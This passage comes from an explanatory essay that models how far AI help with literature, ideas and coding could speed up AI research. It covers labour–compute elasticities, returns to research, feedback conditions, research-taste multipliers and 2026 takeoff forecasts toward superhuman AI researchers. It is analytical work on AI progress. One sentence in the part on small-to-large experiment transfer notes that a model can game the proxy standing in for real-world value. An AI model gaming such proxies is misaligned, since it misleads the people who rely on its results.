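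ln(K/H) = constant + σ ln(w/r),

where K is research compute, H is the number of staff, w is the wage and r is the price of compute. The slope of the line is σ. Whitfill and Wu fitted it to 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and got 2.58. On that estimate researchers substitute for compute very well.

They then tried a version in which research depends on the number of near-frontier experiments a company can afford, which is its research compute divided by the compute in its training runs. They did this because a lab may have to test an idea in a model of nearly frontier size to find out whether it works in a frontier model, and frontier models keep growing. Chips have become cheaper, but training runs have grown so fast that the price of one such experiment has risen faster than wages. This version gives σ = −0.10. A negative elasticity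 is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity were zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

The data are not good enough to show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they set it at one third of training compute for every company in every year, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. An error in this ratio matters only if the true ratio changed over time. In that case both estimates could be wrong, and the frontier-experiments version badly so, because a constant ratio implies that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed. The constant ratio also puts the same training-compute figures on both sides of that version's regression, which probably explains some of its very close fit. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*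 (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 90 per cent of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went on experiments and 10 per cent on final training runs, a ratio of nine to one, whereas Whitfill and Wu assumed one to three.

The estimate of 2.58 also has problems. When Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently, it fell to 0.89. They call their results qualitatively similar across such checks, but an estimate below 1 makes labour and compute complements rather than substitutes. They also note that if raw compute were the right input, adding the size of training runs to the regression shouldn't have changed the result, but it changed completely. Some of the wage data are guesses based on job postings and salary websites, and the headcounts include people who do no research.

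This uncertainty matters less for help with reading and ideas than one might expect. The table keeps labour's weight at 0.55 for today's mix of inputs, holds compute fixed, and varies only σ.

| σ between labour and compute | AI R&D with 1.25× labour | With 4× labour | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00× | 1.00× | 1.00× |
| 0.2 | 1.10× | 1.22× | 1.22× |
| 0.7 | 1.13× | 1.93× | 6.4× |
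| 1 | 1.13× | 2.14× | no limit |
| 2.58 | 1.13× | 2.46× | no limit |

Unless σ is very close to zero, a 25 per cent gain in labour speeds up R&D by 10 to 13 per cent. The top row assumes that labour and compute are exactly balanced. A lab with chips sitting idle because no one is free to design experiments would gain from faster researchers whatever the value of σ.

### The case that automating R&D is not enough

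People who argue about runaway AI progress care mostly about the last column. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue that automating AI R&D alone probably wouldn't speed up AI progress dramatically. They accept that if researchers' effort were the only input, a runaway loop in software would be about as likely as not. But they think research also needs data from experiments. Among the software fields they have studied, AI has had the fastest growth in experiment compute and the fastest progress, each about three- to fourfold a year, which suggests that experiments matter.

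They have no direct estimate of how far thinking can replace experiments, so they use one from a study of US manufacturing, which put σ between labour and capital at 0.7. They say a value like that would stop a runaway loop before software had become even ten times as efficient. They add that people have been automating parts of research for decades, with software libraries, laboratory equipment and more recently AI coding tools, and that the pace of science has barely changed as a result. They admit that all this evidence is low quality.

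The history of partial automation is most relevant to literature tools, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. Nobody knows how fast science would have gone without the libraries. If ideas were getting harder to find, better tools may have kept progress from slowing. Greenblatt's formula also predicts a marginal gain from a tool that saves researchers a fifth of their time.

In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson responds to the manufacturing comparison by working out the maximum speed that a given σ implies. With equal weights on labour and compute, a σ of about 0.7 means that software could never improve more than six times as fast as today on the same chips, even with an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers. Davidson finds any limit below ten times today's speed implausible, because researchers with unlimited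 time to think could design better experiments, stop failing ones early, learn more from small ones and optimise every part of the system. Small-scale experiments have no equivalent in a factory making washing machines. He thinks σ most likely lies between about 0.83 and 1, which puts the limit at roughly 30 times today's speed or higher.

Davidson has other objections to the borrowed number. Studies of manufacturing look at what happens when firms hire more workers, but don't measure the effect of hiring smarter ones. They also draw on data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold, whereas full automation would multiply research labour by many powers of ten. And as algorithms become more efficient, the same chips can run more experiments at a given level of capability. A sceptic can reply that only near-frontier experiments count. Davidson answers that the number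 of these the world could run has fallen for ten years without slowing algorithmic progress. Whitfill and Wu can't test that with their data, since they assume the number stayed constant. Continued progress despite fewer such experiments is evidence against a σ near zero, unless research was limited by a shortage of people, not experiments, for most of those ten years.

Davidson gives a 10 to 40 per cent chance that effective training compute could rise 100,000-fold within a year with no new hardware. For partial automation, his list of ways to save compute matters more than that forecast. Nearly everything on the list is research cognition. An AI that picks better experiments, or uses the literature to rule out ones that will fail, reduces the compute a lab needs, while an AI that only writes code lets the lab use up its experiment compute faster. So σ may depend on which parts of research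 AI can do, and an estimate made while AI helps mainly with coding could be too low for later periods.

### Returns to research effort

A modest gain could still matter if it compounds, with better research producing better AI that then does better research. Whether it compounds depends partly on how quickly ideas get harder to find. Chan and colleagues summarise this with a parameter, r, the returns to research effort. Roughly, r is how many times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. If AI did all the research, each gain in efficiency would enlarge the AI workforce in proportion. Progress would then accelerate if r were above 1 and slow down if it were below.

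*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects published estimates of r, which range from 0.83 for computer chess to 1.89 for language models. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* concludes that returns are probably high enough for acceleration, and that labs could plausibly work around limited compute and months-long training runs. Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 and nothing else got in the way, AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation.

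These estimates usually credit all past progress to researchers, although experiment compute was also growing quickly. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, give compute an exponent of about two thirds. If only labour grows, progress depends on the remaining third, labour's exponent, so the returns fall about threefold. A range of 1.2 to 1.9 would become 0.4 to 0.6, well below what acceleration requires.

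### The feedback condition

All of that concerns a lab where AI does everything. Cunningham and colleagues give a condition that also applies while people still do much of the work. They ask when AI progress would keep speeding up with no growth in human labour, compute or other outside inputs, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. It happens if

return to R&D × effect of capability on research effort × effect of algorithms on capability > 1.

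Here r is again the return to R&D, but research effort now includes experiment compute and the compute that runs AI researchers, each weighted by its share of spending. If algorithmic progress has been steady, r equals the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues take efficiency and effort each to be tripling every year, so r is 1.

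The effect of algorithms on capability is the best measured of the three. Capability is measured with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. The score rises by about 6.5 points when effective compute grows by a factor of 2.72 (the number e, which keeps the logarithms simple). This gain is assumed to be the same whether the growth in effective compute comes from better algorithms or from more training compute.

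That leaves the effect of capability on research effort, or how much more research gets done for each extra point on the index. They have almost no direct evidence for it, so they calculate the value that would just meet the condition, which is 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15 per cent a point.

Suppose algorithms become 2.72 times as efficient, which adds 6.5 points. If each point adds 15 per cent to research effort, compounded continuously, effort also grows 2.72-fold. With a return of 1, this extra effort makes algorithms another 2.72 times as efficient, matching the first improvement. If each point adds more than 15 per cent, each improvement is larger than the one before. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research 15 per cent more productive.

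Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual figure at about 9 per cent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. If uplift rose from 1 (no speedup) to the fourfold figure in Anthropic's survey over those 16 points, each point multiplied it by 4^(1/16), or about 1.09.

That is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. It also describes staff, while the condition concerns all research effort, including compute. Under Greenblatt's formula, four times the labour gives 2.14 times the R&D, which works out at 5 per cent a point.

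The threshold is no more certain, because the return of 1 rests on an estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples every year. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate of tenfold a year for everything that goes into a model, not only its initial training. Using that estimate in the same calculation raises the return to 2.1 and lowers the threshold to about 7 per cent, which the 9 per cent exceeds. The 9 per cent is also an average over a period in which AI was becoming more useful, so the latest point may have been worth more than the earlier ones. In a METR note, two of the paper's economists call the calibration very loose and say they can't rule out a substantial acceleration.

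Help with reading and ideas contributes little to this loop when it is counted as time saved. If the hypothetical team's 13 per cent gain in R&D had come over the same 16 points of capability, it would have added about 0.8 per cent per point, well below the threshold of somewhere between 7 and 15 per cent per point.

### Compounding below the threshold

A loop too weak to sustain itself still amplifies a gain. At 9 per cent a point, the three terms multiply to about 0.59, so each round is worth 59 per cent of the round before, measured in logarithms. The total is

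1 + 0.59 + 0.35 + 0.21 + … ≈ 2.4

times the initial effect.

The figure of 1.09 for the team's AI progress applies at the moment the help arrives. Further improvements get harder as algorithms improve, so without the loop, a single increase in research effort speeds up progress for a while, then the pace drifts back to where it was, leaving the team with a lead. With a return of 1, a lab that permanently raises its research effort by 13 per cent ends up with algorithms 13 per cent more efficient than they would have been. If algorithms triple in efficiency every year, that is a lead of about six weeks. The loop increases it to about fourteen weeks.

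The lab keeps those fourteen weeks but won't gain more unless the help keeps improving. A literature tool that stays the same provides a one-time gain, no matter how many years people use it.

### Growth spurts

The condition can also hold for a time and then fail. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to be much better at improving some parts of model training than others, and show how this could produce a growth spurt.

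Suppose training a model involves two necessary processes, each using half of the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. If AI makes that process ten times as efficient, the total compute needed falls from 100 units to 55, so training as a whole becomes 1.8 times as efficient. If AI makes it a hundred times as efficient, the total falls to 50.5 units and the overall gain is 1.98. The overall gain can't exceed 2, however much that process improves. Early on, the feedback may be strong enough to accelerate progress, but it weakens as the other process comes to use nearly all of the compute.

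Some improvements also have their own upper limit. If the low-level code that runs calculations on a chip already uses half of the chip's capacity, AI can at most double the code's efficiency.

Cunningham and colleagues expect the biggest boosts where answers are easy to check, as in making a trained model run faster, and smaller ones in designing new architectures, where checking requires costly experiments. So far the boosts seem to have been in engineering. According to Kwa, Anthropic said in April 2026 that the acceleration from AI was concentrated in "engineering execution rather than research judgment".

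If such a spurt stalls, help with the neglected part becomes much more valuable. In the example, once AI has made one process a hundred times as efficient, doubling the efficiency of the other nearly doubles overall efficiency. Doing so at the start would have raised it by a third. Help with ideas for architectures could therefore add little during a spurt in engineering but a great deal after it. This holds only if the help is with the part that is stuck, so summaries of papers about faster chip code would come too late to matter.

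### Feedback through the whole economy

Labs also buy more chips when AI earns more money. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models this loop alongside the one in research. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and 5 per cent of the tasks in other sectors leads within six years to a singularity, meaning growth without limit in finite time.

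The same four economists explain the work for a general audience in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*. They say that automating 13 per cent of tasks in every sector would be enough for explosive growth, and that automating 8 per cent would double the economy's long-run growth rate. The 13 per cent is a share of tasks across the whole economy that AI does alone, so it is unrelated to the 15 per cent in Cunningham and colleagues' condition.

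Davidson and colleagues get such low thresholds because they combine tasks with a Cobb-Douglas function, which sets no limit on how much a lab can gain from AI that only reads. They say explicitly that this assumption rules out bottlenecks.

They nevertheless think bottlenecks are important, and show that explosive growth is possible despite them if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. On this view, how soon AI takes over the next task after reading matters more than how much today's tools help with reading.

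### Doing more tasks and doing them cheaply

Tadepalli builds both requirements into one model, in which acceleration sustains itself only if capability and efficiency both improve fast enough. Capability is the share of research tasks AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work a unit of compute does on those tasks. If only efficiency improves, AI needs less and less compute for its own tasks, but the tasks left to people limit overall progress. If only capability improves, a fixed stock of chips has to cover more and more tasks, so each task gets less compute.

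Each requirement is met if its return exceeds 1. Tadepalli's baseline return is 1.07 for efficiency, barely enough, and 3.45 for capability. When Tadepalli varied the inputs over the range of published evidence, both returns exceeded 1 in 49 per cent of 200,000 simulated cases, though Tadepalli says this share is not a probability. The efficiency return was the lower of the two in 80 per cent of cases. The model leaves out experiment compute, so the objections of Erdil and Barnett apply to it in full.

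Tadepalli treats quality and cost as interchangeable within a single task, so doing an automated task better counts as a gain in efficiency. If an AI already writes literature reviews, improving them would help meet the efficiency requirement, which is the one closer to failing. But one improved tool raises efficiency only once, and efficiency has to keep growing year after year.

Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that standard models also put no limit on how many AI researchers can usefully work at once. At any moment, a lab's methods for dividing up and recombining work limit how many researchers it can use. If those methods improve as fast as the number of AI researchers grows, the usual conclusions hold. If they improve more slowly, an explosion takes longer, and if they improve too slowly,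 it may not happen. Trammell writes that a million AI researchers would have to, among other things, make plans that don't overlap, learn from one another's results and combine their work. Much of that is reading and synthesis, so a tool that saves a small team a few hours a week might determine how many researchers can work usefully in a lab that has a million of them.

Tadepalli's comfortable figure for capability, 3.45, is based on METR's time horizons. A model's horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that it completes half of the time. Tadepalli assumes that a model can do every research task shorter than its horizon and none that are longer, so each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 per cent of the work still left to people. By that rule, AI should be able to choose the next experiment, which a researcher can do in an afternoon, before it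 can manage a week of routine debugging. Owen's interviewees said that planning takes little time but matters enormously. If AI is worse at such judgements than at coding tasks of the same length, 3.45 is too high.

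## Research taste: ideation as a multiplier on experiments

A model that counts hours gives little weight to choosing experiments, because choosing them takes so little time. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, instead measures research taste by how much progress a lab gets from a given amount of experiment compute. A lab that doubles its taste therefore makes twice as much progress with the same compute.

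### AI 2027's milestones

In the takeoff forecast published with AI 2027 in April 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland describe four stages of AI and guess the research progress multiplier at each.

| Milestone | What the AI can do | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | Matches the company's best coder at 30 times the speed, with 30 copies for every human researcher | 5× |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Does the same for the whole of AI research | 25× |
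| Superintelligent AI researcher | Exceeds the best researcher by twice the gap between the best and the median | 250× |
| Artificial superintelligence | Is vastly better than the best human at every cognitive task | 2,000× |

They also guess how long people would need to get from one stage to the next without AI, then shorten that time to account for AI's speedup. For example, people might need four years to get from a superhuman coder to a superhuman researcher, which would take 0.8 years at a constant fivefold speedup. The median in their simulation is only 0.3 years, because the speedup rises towards 25-fold during that period and because there is some chance that the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman researcher.

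The coder writes code about a hundred times as fast, but its multiplier is only 5 because experiments still take time to run. Kokotajlo and Lifland list what a lab could do if coding took almost no time or effort. The lab could give all its chips to the most important team for a while, since that team would have its next experiment ready almost at once. It could also run smaller experiments, catch bugs before they ruin a run, and test more variables at a time. They multiply their guesses for these gains, get 5.8, and settle on 5. This figure leaves out any help the coder gives with choosing experiments. They expect some, since they think the first superhuman coder would have about the same research taste as a 25th-percentile researcher at the company, and they note that including it would raise the figure.

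The increase from 25 to 250 comes entirely from taste. Kokotajlo and Lifland asked eight friends who had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone in the company were as good as its best person rather than its median person. The median answer was 6.25 times, or 3.25 times for taste alone. A superintelligent researcher is two such gaps above the best human, so its taste makes research 3.25², or about 10, times faster.

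Eight friends' guesses are weak evidence for a factor of ten. Multiplying separate guesses has problems too. When Kokotajlo and Lifland did this for the superhuman researcher, including a guess for taste, they got 417, decided it was too high, and used 25 from surveys instead. In an earlier survey, five current or former employees of frontier labs estimated that 30 fast AI copies of every colleague would speed up progress about 5 times, but their estimates for the separate causes multiplied to 14. People seem to ignore the overlap between gains when they estimate them one by one, which is a reason to distrust the figure of 5 for the coder as well.

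For the years before the superhuman coder, AI 2027 interpolated the multiplier. When AI was halfway there, measured in orders of magnitude of effective compute, the logarithm of its multiplier was half that of the final multiplier. If the multiplier starts at 1 and ends at 5, the halfway value is √5, or about 2.2. AI 2027 therefore gave early AI help plenty of credit, but didn't distinguish between kinds of help, such as debugging, literature reviews and suggestions for experiments.

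### From ideas to software efficiency

The AI Futures Model, which replaced this forecast in December 2025, calculates the multiplier from its causes.

The model starts with coding labour, which consists of many tasks. AI can do more of these tasks as effective compute grows, but they are hard to substitute for one another (σ is one third), so the ones AI can't do limit total coding labour. The model then takes roughly the square root of that total to discount for coders working in parallel.

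Coding labour and experiment compute together produce experiments. The elasticity between them is about 0.87, near the bottom of the range that Davidson thinks most likely for labour and compute. Extra compute has diminishing returns, with an exponent of 0.65, so ten times as many chips count as about 4.5 times as many.

Taste then sets what the experiments are worth:

research effort = taste × experiments.

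Software efficiency, S, grows with research effort but gets harder to improve:

growth rate of S = research effort ÷ S^β.

If β were 1, a lab that had doubled its software efficiency would need twice the research effort to keep improving at the same rate. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by S. More effective compute improves AI's coding and taste, and the loop starts again.

Coding is the only labour input in this chain. Hours spent reading, planning and interpreting aren't included, so a tool that halves reading time adds nothing unless researchers spend the saved time writing code. Taste covers setting research directions, selecting experiments and learning from them, and reading and synthesis count only if they improve one of these. If a literature tool saves hours and leads to a better experiment, this model counts only the better experiment, whereas a task-based model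 would count only the hours saved.

Lifland had written a model in early 2024 that could have recorded both effects. It contains a pool of 10,000 possible experiments, each with its own value and times for design, programming, running and analysis. Help with thinking could shorten design and analysis, or lead a team to a better experiment. Kokotajlo and Lifland thought the approach had some promise but had no time to explore it.

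### What below-human taste adds

In the AI Futures Model, a researcher with median taste scores 1, and a researcher at the 99.9th percentile, about 3.1 standard deviations higher, scores 3.7. Each standard deviation therefore multiplies taste by about 1.5.

AI taste rises on this scale as effective compute grows. Lifland first estimated the rate, called the taste slope, at 2.1 standard deviations for each year's worth of progress at a recent pace. That makes the AI's choices nearly two and a half times as valuable each year. The modellers had little direct evidence for the figure. They assumed that taste would improve about as quickly as AI systems had moved through the human range on various other measures.

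The model's rule for combining AI with people is simple. AI takes the place of every researcher whose taste is worse than its own, and the lab's taste is the average of the result. With the original settings, the rule gives these values:

| AI's taste | Lab's taste, compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Worse than every researcher's | 1.00× |
| 25th percentile | 1.04× |
| Median | 1.12× |
| 84th percentile | 1.46× |
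| 99.9th percentile | 3.4× |

So an AI's research taste adds nothing until it is better than that of the lab's weakest researcher, and very little until it is better than the median researcher's. An AI with the taste that Kokotajlo and Lifland expected of the first superhuman coder would make research 4 per cent more productive by choosing better experiments.

These low numbers follow from the rule, and nobody has measured them. The rule implies that an adviser with worse judgement than yours can't improve your decisions, but a literature tool with no judgement can find the paper that makes you drop a bad plan. Two mediocre reviewers often do better together than either does alone, because they miss different things. The modellers acknowledge that they leave out how human and AI taste complement each other. That may be the model's most important omission for help with reading and ideas before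 AI can do research by itself.

The average is also questionable because a few senior people set the direction for a whole lab, so their taste matters far more than their share of the headcount suggests. An AI that replaced the judgement of the weakest quarter of researchers might therefore add less than 4 per cent, while one that gave the research director a single good idea could add much more.

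### Where a better experiment enters the formula

Suppose a tool makes each experiment 1.5 times as informative, which is equivalent to an improvement of about one standard deviation in research taste. Greenblatt's formula gives labour an exponent of 0.55 and experiment compute an exponent of 0.45, and the result depends on where in the formula the 1.5 is applied.

| The tool acts like | AI R&D | AI progress |
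|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times the experiment compute | 1.20× | 1.13× |
| Staff working 1.5 times as fast | 1.25× | 1.17× |
| A multiplier on all algorithmic research | 1.50× | 1.33× |

The last column again assumes that two thirds of AI progress comes from algorithms. The gain in overall progress is two and a half times as large in the bottom row as in the top one, though both rows seem to describe the same tool.

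The right row depends on whether the tool saves only chips or also people's work. If it finds evidence that a smaller test model would answer the question just as well, the top row applies, because the lab uses fewer chips but somebody still has to design the experiment, write the code and interpret the result. The bottom row applies if the tool shows that a third of the planned experiments would fail. The lab then saves both the chips and the work those experiments would have taken, and gets the same knowledge from two thirds of the effort.

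The AI Futures Model puts every improvement in taste in the bottom row. A given improvement is therefore worth the same before and after AI automates coding, as in a Cobb-Douglas model of tasks.

As code gets cheaper, compute becomes the main limit on experiments. A tool that only saves compute, for example by helping to design experiments that need less of it, should therefore be worth more to a lab that has already automated its coding. In the AI Futures Model with unlimited coding labour, using compute 1.5 times as efficiently would speed up research 1.3 times (1.5^0.65), compared with 1.2 times under Greenblatt's formula for today's mix.

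### The taste-only singularity

Once AI does all the research, better taste can produce better AI, which has better taste. The modellers ask whether improvements in taste alone, without extra compute or better coding, could make each doubling of the research multiplier take less time than the one before. They call this a taste-only singularity.

The condition follows from the growth equation. Suppose taste doubles m times for each doubling of effective compute. With training compute fixed, taste is then proportional to S^m, and

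growth rate of S ∝ S^m ÷ S^β = S^(m−β).

Progress accelerates if m is greater than β, that is, if taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find. If m is 0.5, an invented value, taste doubles when software efficiency quadruples. If β is 0.4, progress has by then become about 1.74 times as hard, so the rate of progress is 15 per cent higher than at the start. If β is 0.6, progress has become 2.3 times as hard, and the rate is 13 per cent lower.

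The median settings of December 2025 did not produce a taste-only singularity. Each doubling took 20 per cent longer than the last, while in AI 2027 each had taken about 30 per cent less time. But the uncertainty was large, and the doublings got faster in 38 per cent of simulations. In many of the others, AI could still become superintelligent within a few years, because the supply of compute can grow in the model.

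Both sides of the condition rest on weak evidence. The growth equation is a version of the Jones model, which relates research inputs to research outputs. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* attributes the experts' disagreement partly to the flawed data behind such estimates. For taste, the model has to extend the human scale far beyond any human. At nine standard deviations above the median, its original settings imply ideas about 50 times as good as a median researcher's, and nobody knows whether ideas that good exist. Kokotajlo and Lifland argue that taste can improve far beyond the best humans, since they see no sign of it levelling off among the best researchers. They guess that the best possible experiment selection is at least a thousand times better than the top humans'.

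Help with reading could contribute to this loop only if each new version of the AI made better use of what it read, and so chose better experiments than the previous version.

### Why coding comes first

Kokotajlo and Lifland expect AI to automate carrying out experiments before it automates choosing them. Coding has more natural training data, and a developer can check code by running tests, but it is hard to judge whether a piece of research contributed much to its field. They add that AI systems in 2025 already helped more with coding than with choosing experiments.

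The order is also partly a matter of definition. A superhuman AI researcher has to be able to code, so it can't arrive before the superhuman coder. An AI with brilliant judgement that wrote poor code would reach neither milestone, although it could speed up research a great deal. Kokotajlo and Lifland give a 15 per cent chance that the first superhuman coder is, or nearly is, a superhuman researcher, because people are bad at guessing which skills will be hard for machines.

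The AI Futures Model has a similar first milestone, the Automated Coder, an AI so capable that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. At release, the model's median forecast for the older superhuman coder milestone was December 2031, about five years later than the comparable AI 2027 forecast.

About two of those years came from lowering the estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding. In the old model, AI that doubled the pace of software progress kept it doubled forever, because the model did not account for ideas getting harder to find. The modelers also replaced the curve that assigned an AI halfway to the milestone half the logarithm of the final multiplier, and fixed a bug in how they had used it. Another year came from adding experiment compute, which the old timelines model had left out.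 The other two came from slower expected growth in compute and staff and from changes to other settings.

The forecasters had found that they were overrating partial automation in general, so they gave all of it less credit, including help with ideas. The change did not reflect new evidence about research taste.

### The forecasts of 2026

In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder moved closer again, from late 2029 to mid-2028. The AI 2027 scenario was also holding up fairly well. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, an estimate they later revised to about 75 per cent.

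In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) changed how the forecast dates the Automated Coder. The original model used METR's time horizons, but nobody knew what horizon an Automated Coder would need. The authors now prefer a method based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers, and assume that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift is currently 2, that uplift minus 1 doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder would have an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

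Taste plays no part in that calculation. Halstead points out that the group wasn't tracking it as an indicator, even though Claude Opus 5 had matched human experts on research-taste tasks with checkable answers in early results from P-Zero Research. Those results did affect the later part of the forecast. Lifland raised his taste slope from 2.1 to 2.3 standard deviations and the taste of a top researcher from 3.7 to 4 times the median. Kokotajlo's slope was already 3. The group also began to allow for the time needed to train a new model before a lab can benefit from better methods, which made very fast takeoffs less likely.

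By November the forecast had changed far more. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration came from AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used this assessment in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* to work out that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of that happening by November below 4 per cent. All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. Even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously put the chance of one before 2029 at only 50 per cent.

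By Greenblatt's formula, staff would have to work about 3.7 times as fast to produce a 1.7-fold acceleration of all AI progress.

Taste is central to the new forecast. In their simplest method, Lifland and colleagues extend the recent improvement in a straight line until AI taste matches that of the best human researcher, which gives July or September 2027. They also ran the full model and kept only the simulations that matched the 1.7-fold acceleration. These gave a median of February 2027, partly because the AI in them usually started with better taste. In the median case, it already had the taste of a median human researcher in September 2026.

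That starting point is inferred from the overall pace of progress, which doesn't show whether the gain came from better code or better ideas. Median taste also explains little of the acceleration, since by the model's own rule it improves the lab's choices by only about 12 per cent. Faster coding has to account for most of the rest. Taste matters to the forecast because the AI then improves from the level of the median researcher to that of the best. That gap is about 3.1 standard deviations, which at Kokotajlo's slope takes a year of progress at the 2025 pace, or a little over seven months if progress is 1.7 times as fast.

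The forecast therefore depends on two uncertain quantities, the acceleration at Anthropic and the taste slope. For the acceleration, METR thought anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate was plausible, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Lifland and colleagues also tried methods that don't rely on taste. These mostly point to the second half of 2027, though extending staff reports of labour uplift gives mid-2028. Lifland and colleagues couldn't firmly conclude why their earlier model had been wrong.

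### Does taste come from running experiments?

Researchers get much of their taste by trying things and seeing what happens. In the AI Futures Model, an AI's taste depends only on effective compute, regardless of how many experiments it has run or read about. If experience matters, the model could be wrong in either direction.

Automated coding lets a lab run more experiments, so people and AI systems might learn faster than the model assumes. But experience also goes out of date. A feel for what works in small language models may not help much once the lab changes its architecture. Suppose that taste is proportional to relevant experience. Each month, a lab gains 100 experiments' worth of experience and 5 per cent of its existing stock goes out of date. The stock settles at 2,000, where gains and losses balance. If the lab doubles its experiments, the stock rises to 4,000. But if research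 also moves twice as fast, 10 per cent goes out of date each month, so the stock stays at 2,000 and taste does not improve.

The taste-only singularity looks less likely on this view. By definition, it happens with a fixed supply of compute, so AI taste would have to keep doubling while the number of experiments that could inform it grew slowly or not at all.

Reading has a larger role here than in the model. Papers and lab notebooks record other people's experiments, so a researcher or an AI can gain experience from them without using any chips. The first pass through the literature gives a one-time boost, but a large lab adds to its own records every day. Kokotajlo and Lifland suggest ways to train AI on such material. An AI could predict the result of an experiment before it runs or, if its training data stopped six months ago, pick out the most promising breakthroughs since then.

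If P-Zero's early results hold up, an AI can match experts at some judgements without having had a research career. That counts against the strongest version of the objection, that taste requires years of hands-on research. The results don't show how much of the AI's taste came from text and how much from experiments it ran during training.

### From small experiments to useful models

Labs test most ideas in small models first because large runs cost too much. An AI that is excellent at choosing small experiments may still suggest many ideas that fail in a large model, or that improve a benchmark without making the model more useful.

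ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, a LessWrong post, adapts the November forecast to deal with this. Progress in the adapted model takes three steps. The lab finds an improvement at small scale, some share of it survives at large scale ("transfer"), and some share of that turns into real value ("validity"). If an idea looks like a 10 per cent improvement in a small model, and half of the gain survives each of the last two steps, the lab ends up with 2.5 per cent. Better taste can raise either share.

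ronbodkin expects AI to improve quickly at judging transfer, since a lab can compare its small and large runs and train on the difference. Validity is harder to learn because it takes real-world use to measure, and because a model can game the proxy that stands in for it. The post therefore gives transfer the AI Futures Project's slope of 3 standard deviations a year, and validity only 0.5. If a top researcher has four times the median researcher's taste, judgement of transfer becomes about 3.8 times as good with each year's worth of progress, and judgement of validity only about 1.25 times.

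ronbodkin's model predicts AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all tasks by June 2027 with both slopes at 3, and by February 2029 with the lower slope for validity. The lower slope is ronbodkin's assumption, so the later date is no better established than the earlier one. But the twenty-month difference shows how much the forecasts depend on treating taste as one skill that improves at one speed. Even transfer may be harder to learn than ronbodkin expects, because each comparison needs a large run and labs can afford few of them.

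The adapted model also accounts for researchers' limited time, which the AI Futures Model leaves out. Researchers divide this time between implementing experiments, judging them and overseeing AI agents, so a tool that saved them reading time could free hours for judgement.

Some reading bears directly on transfer. If other labs published reports of methods that worked in small models but failed in large ones, a lab could drop similar ideas before paying for a large run. Validity is harder to look up, and the tests behind the recent increases in the taste slope don't cover it well. P-Zero's tasks have checkable answers, so an AI could match the experts on them and still be poor at judging which improvements will matter outside the lab.

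## Models of search: reading as access to existing knowledge

In the AI Futures Model, reading a paper counts only if it leads to a better experiment. Some growth economists have instead built models in which finding and combining existing knowledge is itself an input to discovery. They mostly had drugs, crops and materials in mind, so not every result applies to AI research.

### More combinations than anyone can try

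In *Recombinant Growth*, Weitzman (1998) treats new ideas as combinations of old ones, much as an agricultural research station breeds new plants by crossing existing varieties. Ten varieties give 45 possible pairs, and a hundred give 4,950. A station that can make fifty crosses a year could try every pair of ten varieties within a year, but would need 99 years to try every pair of a hundred. Weitzman concludes that growth is ultimately limited less by our ability to generate new ideas than by our ability to turn many potential ideas into usable ones.

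Charles Jones makes a similar assumption in a later model, where each combination is a recipe of unknown quality. The number of recipes is practically infinite, and growth depends on how many of them people can process. On this view, a chatbot that helps people develop or discard ideas would be more useful than one that suggests two hundred ways to combine published methods, because people already have more recipes than they can process.

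### The burden of knowledge

Researchers can only combine ideas they know about or can find. Benjamin Jones (2009) argues in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* that as knowledge accumulates, each generation may have more to learn before it can contribute. People can respond by studying longer or specialising more narrowly, but then each can do less alone and has to rely more on a team.

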